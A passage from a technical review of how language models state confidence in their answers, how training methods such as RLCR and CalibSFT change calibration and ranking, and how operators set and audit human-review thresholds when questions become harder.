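| RLCR (Brier-based reward) | 65.3% | 14.46 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 31.17 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 8.59 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 18.20 | 0.713 |

RLCR alone cut the calibration error by more than half in mathematics and by a third elsewhere. Training with CalibSFT before RLCR cut the remaining error by about two fifths in both groups. It also raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863 in mathematics and from 0.694 to 0.713 elsewhere. The researchers repeated both versions with three random seeds. In mathematics, the differences in AUROC were several times larger than the variation between seeds, and elsewhere they were still clearly larger.

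Confidence also followed difficulty more closely. With RLCR alone, the correlation across benchmarks between accuracy and mean confidence was 0.77 in mathematics and 0.51 elsewhere. Adding CalibSFT before RLCR raised these to 0.96 and 0.73, and the three most common confidence values then covered only 21% of the mathematics answers.

These results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the variety of numbers as the cause, because CalibSFT also gives the model extra examples of how its success varies. Comparing fine-tuning alone with and without balanced targets separates the two. Without balancing, 92% of the confidences fell on three values, compared with 47% with balancing, yet AUROC on held-out mathematics problems was slightly higher, at 0.817 compared with 0.799. A wider range of numbers therefore doesn't improve the ranking by itself, though the researchers argue that it helps the reinforcement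 learning that follows.

Fine-tuning can also lower confidence too far. After CalibSFT alone, the model got 94.6% of GSM8K's grade-school math problems right, but its ECE rose from 3.4 to 30.6 points. Since the model got only 5.4% of the problems wrong, overconfidence could account for at most 5.4 points of that error. The model had therefore become heavily underconfident on easy questions. Reinforcement learning then reduced the ECE to 2.8 points.

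### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

A model trained to predict its own success could learn which topics it is good at, or it could learn a clue that works on any topic. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found signs of both. They trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic before answering, and tested them on topics not used in training.

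For each question, accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The researchers compared the trained predictions with this and with consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of their spread, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks all of them equally often.

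Before training, the models' stated predictions had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on the test topics. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the models wrote the earlier predictions as numbers, while a small added component computed the later ones from the models' internal activity.

In arithmetic, where the test problems resembled the training problems, the predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about new topics, the predictions followed consistency more closely, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy. Models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency more closely on medical or academic questions. Across individual questions, the predictions moved from accuracy towards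 consistency as the questions became less similar to the training data.

Consistency is a reasonable substitute for accuracy if a model that keeps giving the same answer is usually right. It fails when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, as an example with four options shows:

| Probability on the correct option | Probabilities on the other three | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
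| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 97% | 0.88 |
| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 0.88 |
| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 0 |

The first two rows have the same consistency, so a prediction based on consistency alone must be the same for both. Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25% on the medical questions, even though it almost always chose the same wrong option on many of them. Repeated sampling also can't distinguish consistent errors from consistent correct answers. Yax and colleagues argue that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, which may make such errors undetectable from its internal state.

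Harder questions can affect confidence in opposite ways. Consistency falls along with accuracy when the model doesn't know the answer and its guesses vary, but stays high when it settles on a plausible wrong answer. This may be why the models in *Confidence Bench* recognised plain guesses but could be very confident about the wrong word in a famous book.

### Harder questions and new subjects

Yax and colleagues matched the training and test topics on accuracy, so within each dataset they changed the subject without making the questions harder. Most tests of trained confidence change both subject and difficulty. For example, before training, Qwen3-8B had an average pass rate of 59% on the mathematics benchmarks and 45% on the others, so the larger calibration errors on the others could come from the new subjects, the lower accuracy or both.

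Individual benchmarks suggest that accuracy matters a lot. After RLCR, the model got 52% right on MinervaMath, which belongs to the training subject, and 48% right on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step factual questions that doesn't. ECE was 23 points on MinervaMath and 15 on MuSiQue, and AUROC was 0.62 and 0.66, so at nearly equal accuracy the new subject was no worse on either measure. The largest errors were on factual benchmarks where accuracy was very low, such as PopQA, with 21% right and an ECE of 48 points. MinervaMath and MuSiQue are only one pair of benchmarks, and they differ in more than subject, but the comparison suggests that the gap between the two groups is not entirely a failure to carry over to new subjects.

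A cleaner test of difficulty would be to train a model on easy questions and test it on hard ones from the same exam. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) comes close by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and testing it on the harder ARC-Challenge. The paper reports that its method kept confidence well calibrated under shifts of this kind. However, the increase in difficulty is small compared with going from school problems to an expert exam.

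A very large increase in difficulty may also stop confidence from ranking answers usefully. Some correction methods assume that this ranking survives a shift, even when the confidence values are wrong. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found an AUROC of about 0.5 on very hard biomedical questions, which means confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so the assumption fails there. This agrees with Grimbly's result for the hardest tenth of MMLU.

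Steyvers and colleagues tested new subjects with models of a different kind. They asked GPT-4.1-mini each training question ten times, measured how often its most common answer recurred, and looked up how accurate answers with that level of agreement usually were. The model then learned to state this accuracy as its confidence. The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA, and the last three rows below are subjects outside the training data:

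| Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 61 | 4 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 75 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 42 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 10 | 18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 23 | 18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (law) | 33 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

(An ECE of 75 points on GSM8K is possible only if the model got about a quarter of the problems right or fewer, so it presumably answered without working them out.)

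Training nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar kinds of question. On new subjects, the average error fell by only 3 points, and calibration on TruthfulQA got worse. AUROC rose on all three new subjects, but by an average of 0.05, about a third of the gain on familiar ones. Adding training in which the model compares its confidence on pairs of questions lowered ECE on the new subjects further, to between 13 and 15 points, and raised AUROC to between 0.66 and 0.79.

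### Training repairs the level more than the ranking

Steyvers and colleagues also separated the two effects by training the model to state its raw agreement score, without first converting it to an accuracy. On the three familiar kinds of question, ECE was 25 to 40 points without the conversion and 4 to 8 with it. AUROC hardly differed, at 0.69, 0.78 and 0.87 without the conversion and 0.67, 0.77 and 0.86 with it. The marked answers used in the conversion corrected the level of confidence, while nearly all of the improvement in ranking came from the model's agreement with itself.

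The results for Qwen3-8B on subjects other than mathematics are similar. Combining CalibSFT with any of five reinforcement-learning methods reduced ECE from 46.9 points to between 17 and 19. Four of the combinations raised AUROC from 0.657 to between 0.71 and 0.74, but the fifth lowered it to 0.630. CalibSFT alone also brought the level of confidence closer to accuracy but made confidence worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, as the earlier table shows.

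*CALIBER* reports a similar trade-off in models trained on mathematics and tested on science and factual questions. Its method had lower calibration error than the strongest competing method on GPQA and TriviaQA, but some competing methods ranked answers slightly better.

Training therefore corrects the overall level of confidence more reliably than the ranking of answers by confidence, at least when the model starts out very overconfident. The correction is less reliable when the starting error is small. Of the three new subjects, TruthfulQA had the smallest error before training and was the only one where calibration got worse.

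Confidence scores can also still rank answers usefully after a change of subject, even when the scores themselves become badly inaccurate. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) tested confidence methods on factual questions after mathematics. Sampling agreement, which involves no training, still had an AUROC of 0.739, but its ECE rose to 32.2 points. In a case like this, a small set of marked answers from the new subject could correct the scores.

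## Review thresholds chosen on easier questions

Even with corrected scores, an operator has to choose the confidence threshold above which answers skip human review. Operators usually choose it once, using questions whose answers they already know, and then apply it to new questions. If the new questions are harder, far more mistakes can skip review than the operator planned for.

### Setting a threshold on marked answers

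The operator starts with a set of marked answers and a target error rate for accepted answers, say 10%. For each possible threshold, they count the accepted answers and how many of those are wrong. They then choose the lowest threshold that meets the target, because it leaves the fewest answers to review.

Suppose the earlier model, which gives every answer a confidence of 95%, 80% or 50%, gets 80% of 1,000 easy questions right. If the operator accepts only the answers at 95%, 600 are accepted and 40 of them are wrong (6.7%). If the operator also accepts those at 80%, 820 are accepted and 100 are wrong (12.2%). The threshold therefore has to be above 80%.

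The observed error rate of 6.7% could be lower than the true rate by chance. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, the highest true error rate that would still produce so few errors 5% of the time. For 40 errors in 600 accepted answers, the limit is about 8.6%, which meets the 10% target. If the operator had marked only 100 questions and found 4 errors in 60 accepted answers, the observed rate would still be 6.7%, but the limit would be about 15%, which is above the target.

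An operator who tries many thresholds and keeps the one that performs best, perhaps by chance, loses this protection. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, and *ThinkJev* (2026) start from the strictest threshold, try looser ones step by step and stop at the first one that fails. If even the most confident answers contain too many errors, this procedure accepts no answers.

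Published guarantees also limit different quantities. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes the accepted error rate from the share of all questions that get a wrong answer without review. Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, limit the second quantity with a method called conformal risk control. They choose the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers accepted) / n ≤ α − (1 − α) / n

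where n is the number of marked questions and α is the target. With 200 marked questions and a 5% target, this allows nine wrong answers. The chance that the next question gets a wrong answer without review is then at most 5%. But if the system accepts only 20% of questions, a quarter of the accepted answers could be wrong without breaking that promise. *LEC* (2025) instead limits the accepted error rate directly, and declares a target infeasible if no threshold meets it.

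These guarantees all require exchangeability, which means that shuffling the marked questions together with the new ones wouldn't change any of the probabilities. It holds if the operator draws both at random from the same stream of questions. It fails if the marked questions are school problems and the new ones come from a competition, and the operator can't detect this failure from the formula.

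### The same threshold on harder questions

Now suppose the model gets only 30% of a new batch of 1,000 questions right, and the operator keeps accepting answers at 95%. The outcome depends on whether the ranking has changed:

| | Easy questions | Hard, same ranking | Hard, worse ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60% | 35% | 56% |
| Sent to a reviewer | 40% | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 140 | 350 |
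| Accepted error rate | 6.7% | 40% | 62.5% |

With the same ranking, the review load rises from 40% to 65%, so the operator at least has a sign that something has changed. With the worse ranking, it rises by only 4 percentage points, while the accepted error rate grows to more than nine times the original. An operator who watches only the number of reviews would probably miss the increase in errors.

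Estimating accuracy from the share of accepted answers would make this worse. If 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones reach 95% confidence, as on the easy questions, then

accuracy = (accepted share − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2)

For the hard questions with the same ranking, this gives (0.35 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 30%, which is correct. With the worse ranking, it gives 72%. The other two confidence levels suggest that the formula no longer applies, because 27% of answers have 80% confidence and 17% have 50%, whereas an accuracy of 72% would predict 23% and 21%. But finding the actual accuracy requires marked answers.

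*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives a general bound on the expected share of all questions that get a wrong accepted answer after the questions change. This expected share is at most the original target plus a measure of the distance between the old and new question distributions. In the example, the share rises from 4% to 14% or 35%. The operator can't calculate the bound from the easy questions alone, because the distance also depends on the new questions.

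### If only the success rate changed

When the ranking is unchanged, the earlier odds formula corrects the probabilities. The model's odds of success fall from 4 to 0.43, so the operator multiplies the observed odds at each confidence level by their ratio, 0.107. At 95% confidence, the odds fall from 14 to 1.5, and the corrected probability is 60%.

The calculation has to start from the observed accuracy. Starting from the stated 95% would give 67%, which is too high because the model was already slightly overconfident on the easy questions. The operator also needs to estimate the new success rate, which requires marking some answers from the new batch.

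The corrected probabilities are accurate, but they don't bring the accepted error rate back down. To see why, compare how common a confidence level is among right answers with how common it is among wrong ones. This likelihood ratio has to be at least

(odds needed) / (odds of success on the whole set)

for the answers at that level to be right often enough. Being right 93% of the time means odds of 13.3. On the easy questions the ratio therefore has to be 13.3 / 4 = 3.3, and the 95% group supplies 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. On the hard questions it has to be 13.3 / 0.43 = 31, and the group still supplies 3.5. No threshold can meet the old target, so every answer has to go to a reviewer. A model with a finer confidence scale might have a small group with a ratio of 31, but the operator would then be accepting very few answers. The forecasts for open conjectures had a similar problem, since even among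 those of at least 75%, about three in four conjectures stayed unsettled.

A high enough error rate forces a lot of review even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose a share μ of all answers is wrong and the target is α. An operator who accepts a share s can let through at most αs wrong answers, and the other μ − αs have to fit among the 1 − s that go to review. Solving for the smallest possible review load gives

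share reviewed ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

For the hard questions and a 10% target, this minimum is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.9, or two thirds of the answers. Kotte recommends calculating it before setting a threshold, because it may show that the target can't be met.

Kotte's results come close to isolating a change in success rate. Averaged over five open models, the error rate was 44% on TriviaQA and 80% on Natural Questions, but sampling agreement ranked the answers almost equally well on both, with average AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.81. Even so, the minimum share of answers that must be reviewed to keep the error rate among the rest at 10% rises from 38% to 78%.

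### If the ranking got worse

Rescaling a model's confidence scores can't fix how they rank its answers, so the operator needs a better signal or more review. Even with a moderately good ranking, the operator may have to review many answers.

In the earlier simulation by Yona and colleagues, cutting errors from 25% to 5% at an AUROC of 0.71 also removed 52% of the right answers. This loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. The researchers drew the confidence scores of right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions and then calibrated them almost perfectly, so the loss comes from the overlap alone.

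The 5% is a share of all questions. If the system keeps 48% of its right answers, the right answers it accepts cover 36% of all questions and the wrong ones cover 5%, so about 12% of the answers it accepts are wrong. To lower that error rate to 5% with the same distributions, the system would have to reject roughly 97% of its right answers. This loss depends on the shape of the distributions at very high confidence, so it could be quite different for a real model.

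The same distributions can be used to estimate the effect of harder questions if AUROC stays at 0.71. If 70% of answers are wrong, a threshold that limits accepted wrong answers to 5% of all questions would accept only about 22% of the right answers. Around 43% of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

Training a model to state its confidence better mostly corrects the overall level of confidence, so ranking right answers above wrong ones more reliably may require other information. Bhattacharyya and colleagues combined a model's confidence with six other self-ratings, such as effort and ability. On hard tasks, a trained combination raised AUROC by an average of 0.11 for proprietary models and 0.17 for open ones, compared with confidence alone. A plain average of the ratings lowered AUROC by about 0.1, so the operator needs answers marked right or wrong to learn the weights.

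Other combinations of signals have helped less. Kotte merged signals such as token probabilities and sampling agreement, but this raised AUROC by only 0.004 on average, and no additional model-task pair met its target. A new signal is therefore worth testing on graded answers to hard questions before anyone relies on it.

### Measured failures

Kamath, Jia and Liang found this problem before chatbots became common. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), they tested a small language model that found answers in Wikipedia passages. Half the test questions were familiar and half came from other datasets. The model's probabilities were too high on the unfamiliar questions, so a single threshold accepted too many of those answers. The system could answer 48% of all questions while maintaining 80% accuracy.

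The researchers then trained a second program to predict the model's mistakes from its top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. When the training data also included the model's mistakes on a third dataset, the share of questions answered rose to 56%, compared with the 75% that a perfect ranking would have allowed. Examples of the model failing on unfamiliar questions therefore helped even when they came from a different source than the test questions, but most of the possible improvement remained.

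Gu and colleagues measured what happens when a threshold moves from easy to hard mathematics. Each model wrote 16 solutions per problem, and the confidence was the winning answer's share of the votes, with more weight for solutions that a separate scoring model preferred. The researchers set thresholds on 200 school problems from GSM8K and used them on competition problems from MATH. The target was for at most 5% of all problems to get a wrong answer without review:

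| Model | Accuracy, GSM8K → MATH | Accepted on MATH | Wrong and accepted, share of all problems | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73% → 72% | 61% | 4.3% | 6.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 87% → 62% | 66% | 15.0% | 22.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 91% → 59% | 90% | 34.1% | 38.0% |

The threshold still kept errors to the target for Qwen3-1.7B, which did about equally well on both sets. For the other two models, errors were three and almost seven times the target. The threshold accepted 86% of Gemma's answers to the school problems, and about 5% of those were wrong. On the competition problems it accepted slightly more, and 38% were wrong, so reviewers would have had slightly fewer answers to check despite the increase in errors.

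The number of wrong answers above a threshold can grow because the model gives more wrong answers or because a larger share of them clears the threshold. Gu and colleagues separated these two factors. For Gemma, the increase in wrong answers multiplied the number above the threshold by 4.6, and the larger share multiplied it by 1.7. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the factors were 2.9 and 1.1. The lower success rate accounted for most of the increase in both models, although Gemma's wrong answers also became more confident.

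A review threshold chosen on hard problems is safe on easy ones but can be too strict to be useful. When the researchers set Gemma's threshold using MATH, the system sent every GSM8K problem to review, although Gemma got 91% of them right.

A smaller change in difficulty than moving from school problems to competitions can also make a threshold miss its target. Salem and colleagues tested three small models on multiple-choice science questions, with a target of 10% errors among accepted answers. They set the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard ones from a third to a half. They used a different model's scores to decide which questions counted as hard. The threshold missed the target in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 9% to 11% when the mix stayed the same. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, 2% to 7% of trials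 missed the target. When they set the threshold for Qwen3-4B on easy questions only and used it on hard ones, 23% of the accepted answers were wrong.

In 16 runs, Kotte chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. Some runs went from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, and others went between collections of text in which models had to find names. In 14 of the 16, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the 10% target. The overall error rate on the new data was at least 40% every time, so any method would have had to send many answers to review to meet the target.

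Some thresholds chosen on easier questions still work on much harder ones. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that sends a problem to a stronger model when a weaker one is uncertain. With a threshold set on MATH-500, the system sent about 20% of MATH-500 problems to the stronger model when it used token-level confidence and 25% when it used verbalized confidence. On the harder AIME problems, confidence fell enough that those shares rose to 98% and 78%, and accuracy was at most one point below that of the stronger model. However, the system no longer saved tokens, and used 33% and 14% more than the stronger model would have used alone.

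Strict acceptance rules can also avoid errors by accepting no answers. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a rule that accepts an answer only if a formal proof supports it. Accuracy was 91% on MATH-500 but 40% on a set of AMC and AIME problems, where the rule accepted nothing at a 10% risk target.

### Guarantees that allow for a change

Exchangeability is a strong assumption, and some methods replace it with a weaker one. If hard questions are rare in the marked set but common in the new batch, the operator can weight each marked hard question by how many times more common its kind has become. This works only if the model's error rate on each kind of question stays the same and the marked set contains some questions of every kind in the new batch, including any competition problems.

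It also requires good estimates of the weights. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) considers an operator who wants to answer at least a certain share of new questions automatically and also limit the accepted error rate. It proves that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can guarantee both in every case, however much data is available. In 1,024 simulated settings, a method given the exact weights certified 583, while one that had to estimate them certified 8. Neither method violated its guarantee. When the researchers tried to move from Wikipedia questions to news questions, their method did not issue a certificate.

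Another approach is to adjust the threshold as marked answers come in. Kotte found that this helps when the questions change gradually. In one test it cut missed targets from 15 out of 25 to 1. It made no difference in the 16 moves between datasets, where it still missed the target 14 times at every adjustment speed tested. A stricter method, which accepts answers only while it has enough evidence that the error rate is low, met the target in all 16.

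The stricter method needs marks for the answers it holds back as well as those it accepts. Kotte proves that a procedure can't both accept answers and guarantee the target at all times if it gets marks only for accepted answers and the questions can change in any way. Such a procedure can't detect that a new batch is bad until it has accepted some answers from it.

Systems that route questions between models have the same limits. Dou, Lian and Li (2026) point out in *Conformal Cascade* that operators have to re-tune a confidence threshold for every new pair of models, benchmark or distribution of difficulty. Their alternative samples 16 answers and discards those that come up too rarely. If exactly one answer remains, the system accepts it; otherwise it passes the question to a larger model. With K models and an error allowance of α for each, the chance of accepting a wrong answer this way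 is at most Kα. But this guarantee also requires exchangeability, so it has to be re-established when the questions get harder. *RouteNLP* (2026) sets its thresholds with 500 marked examples per task and model, and recommends that operators treat these thresholds as a starting point and keep monitoring them.

### Checking a harder batch

An operator can check whether an old threshold still works without marking the whole new batch. The operator first groups the questions by a sign of difficulty available before marking, such as subject, number of reasoning steps or another model's confidence. The confidence score the threshold is applied to is a poor choice, because the "hard" group would by definition contain few answers above the threshold. In the easy-to-hard test by Salem and colleagues, grouping by the model's own confidence made the transferred threshold look safe because it accepted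 no answers from the hard group. The 23% error rate appeared only when they used a different model to define difficulty.

Grouping questions by difficulty also shows whether confidence helps predict errors once difficulty is known. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that earlier studies of model routing hadn't made this comparison. If confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers within a group, the operator might as well review whole groups.

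The next step is to mark a random sample of the accepted answers in each hard group. If there are no errors in n checks, the 95% upper limit on the accepted error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 4.9% for 60 checks. With one error in 60 the limit is 7.7%, and with two it is 10.1%. The table gives the number of checks needed to bring the limit down to a target:

| Target | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
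|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The operator should choose the sample size in advance, since stopping as soon as the count looks good would make the limit too low. A larger sample also makes it more likely that a good threshold will be confirmed. If the true error rate is 2%, a sample of 60 has only a 30% chance of containing no errors, so the operator would usually fail to confirm a 5% target that the threshold meets. With 181 checks and up to four errors allowed, the chance of confirming it is about 70%.

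Testing several groups requires a larger sample from each, because every group is another chance to pass by luck. For a target error rate of 5%, dividing the 5% risk of a false pass among three groups raises the number of error-free checks each group needs from 59 to 80. High error rates take far fewer checks to detect. If 40% of the accepted answers are wrong, as in the example, ten checks will almost certainly include at least one error.

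If a group fails, the operator can set a new threshold for it using marked answers at all confidence levels. Human reviewers already examine the answers below the old threshold, so they can record which ones were right. The operator has to weight the reviews and the audit correctly, because the reviews cover every low-confidence answer and the audit covers only a sample of the others.

The number of marked answers needed to set a threshold depends on which error rate it is meant to limit. Salem and colleagues wanted at most 10% of accepted answers to be wrong, and found that 25 marked answers from a new dataset weren't enough to accept anything. With 50, Llama 3.1 8B could answer 28% of the questions automatically, and with 250 it could answer 68%. Gu and colleagues instead limited wrong accepted answers as a share of all problems, and needed only 25 marked competition problems to bring that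 share back under 10%. But for Gemma the new threshold accepted just 19% of the problems, and about a third of those answers were still wrong.

Separate thresholds work mainly because they are stricter. When Salem and colleagues tightened a single threshold until it accepted as many answers as the separate ones, it protected the hard group about as well in five of six comparisons. A single threshold is simpler to operate but saves no marking, because finding the right strictness still requires marked hard questions. Thresholds also need to be checked again after any change to the prompt. When Salem and colleagues added an instruction to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 7% to 20%.

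If no threshold meets the target, or reviewers have limited time, the operator can have them review a fixed share of the answers, starting with the lowest-ranked. In the example, 700 of the 1,000 hard answers are wrong. Suppose reviewers can read 400 of them. A random 400 would include about 280 wrong answers, while the lowest-ranked 400 would include about 366 if the ranking is unchanged and 319 if it is worse. This uses reviewers' time well, but it doesn't limit the error rate, and more than half of the accepted answers are still wrong in both cases.

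### When experts can't mark the answers reliably

The procedure depends on correct marking, which is hardest to get for the hardest questions. If experts overlook half of the errors, then finding none in 60 checks puts the upper limit on the true error rate at about 10%, twice the figure from the formula. If they overlook two thirds of the errors, and 10% of the accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 13% chance of appearing free of errors, compared with 0.2% under perfect marking.

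The operator could correct for this if they knew how many errors the experts miss, but testing the experts on easier questions won't reveal that number. The wrong answers that get past a threshold are often the most plausible ones, which experts probably also miss most often.

Marking right answers as wrong makes a threshold too strict, whereas experts who overlook plausible errors make it too loose. Gu and colleagues found 35 problems among 1,300 from MATH where all 16 of Qwen3-14B's solutions agreed on an answer that the automatic marking rejected. At least 24 of these answers were correct but in a different form, such as −1/4 instead of −0.25. No threshold could remove these apparent errors, so with a 2% target the system sent every problem to review in 90% of trials. Salem and colleagues got a similar result when they reversed 10% of the marks at random, which cut the share of questions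 that Qwen3-4B could answer automatically from 85% to under 9%.

Unreliable experts also weaken the review itself. In the example with the unchanged ranking, 560 wrong answers go to reviewers and 140 don't. If the reviewers catch only half of the 560, then 420 of the 1,000 final answers are wrong, and sending more answers to review would help less than the calculations above suggest. Having two experts mark each answer independently exposes some doubtful cases, but not the errors that both miss. The operator can sometimes use a check that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, such as running a program, verifying a formal proof or waiting for the outcome of a prediction. Without such a check, an audit can measure how often experts accept the model's answers, but not how often the answers are right.
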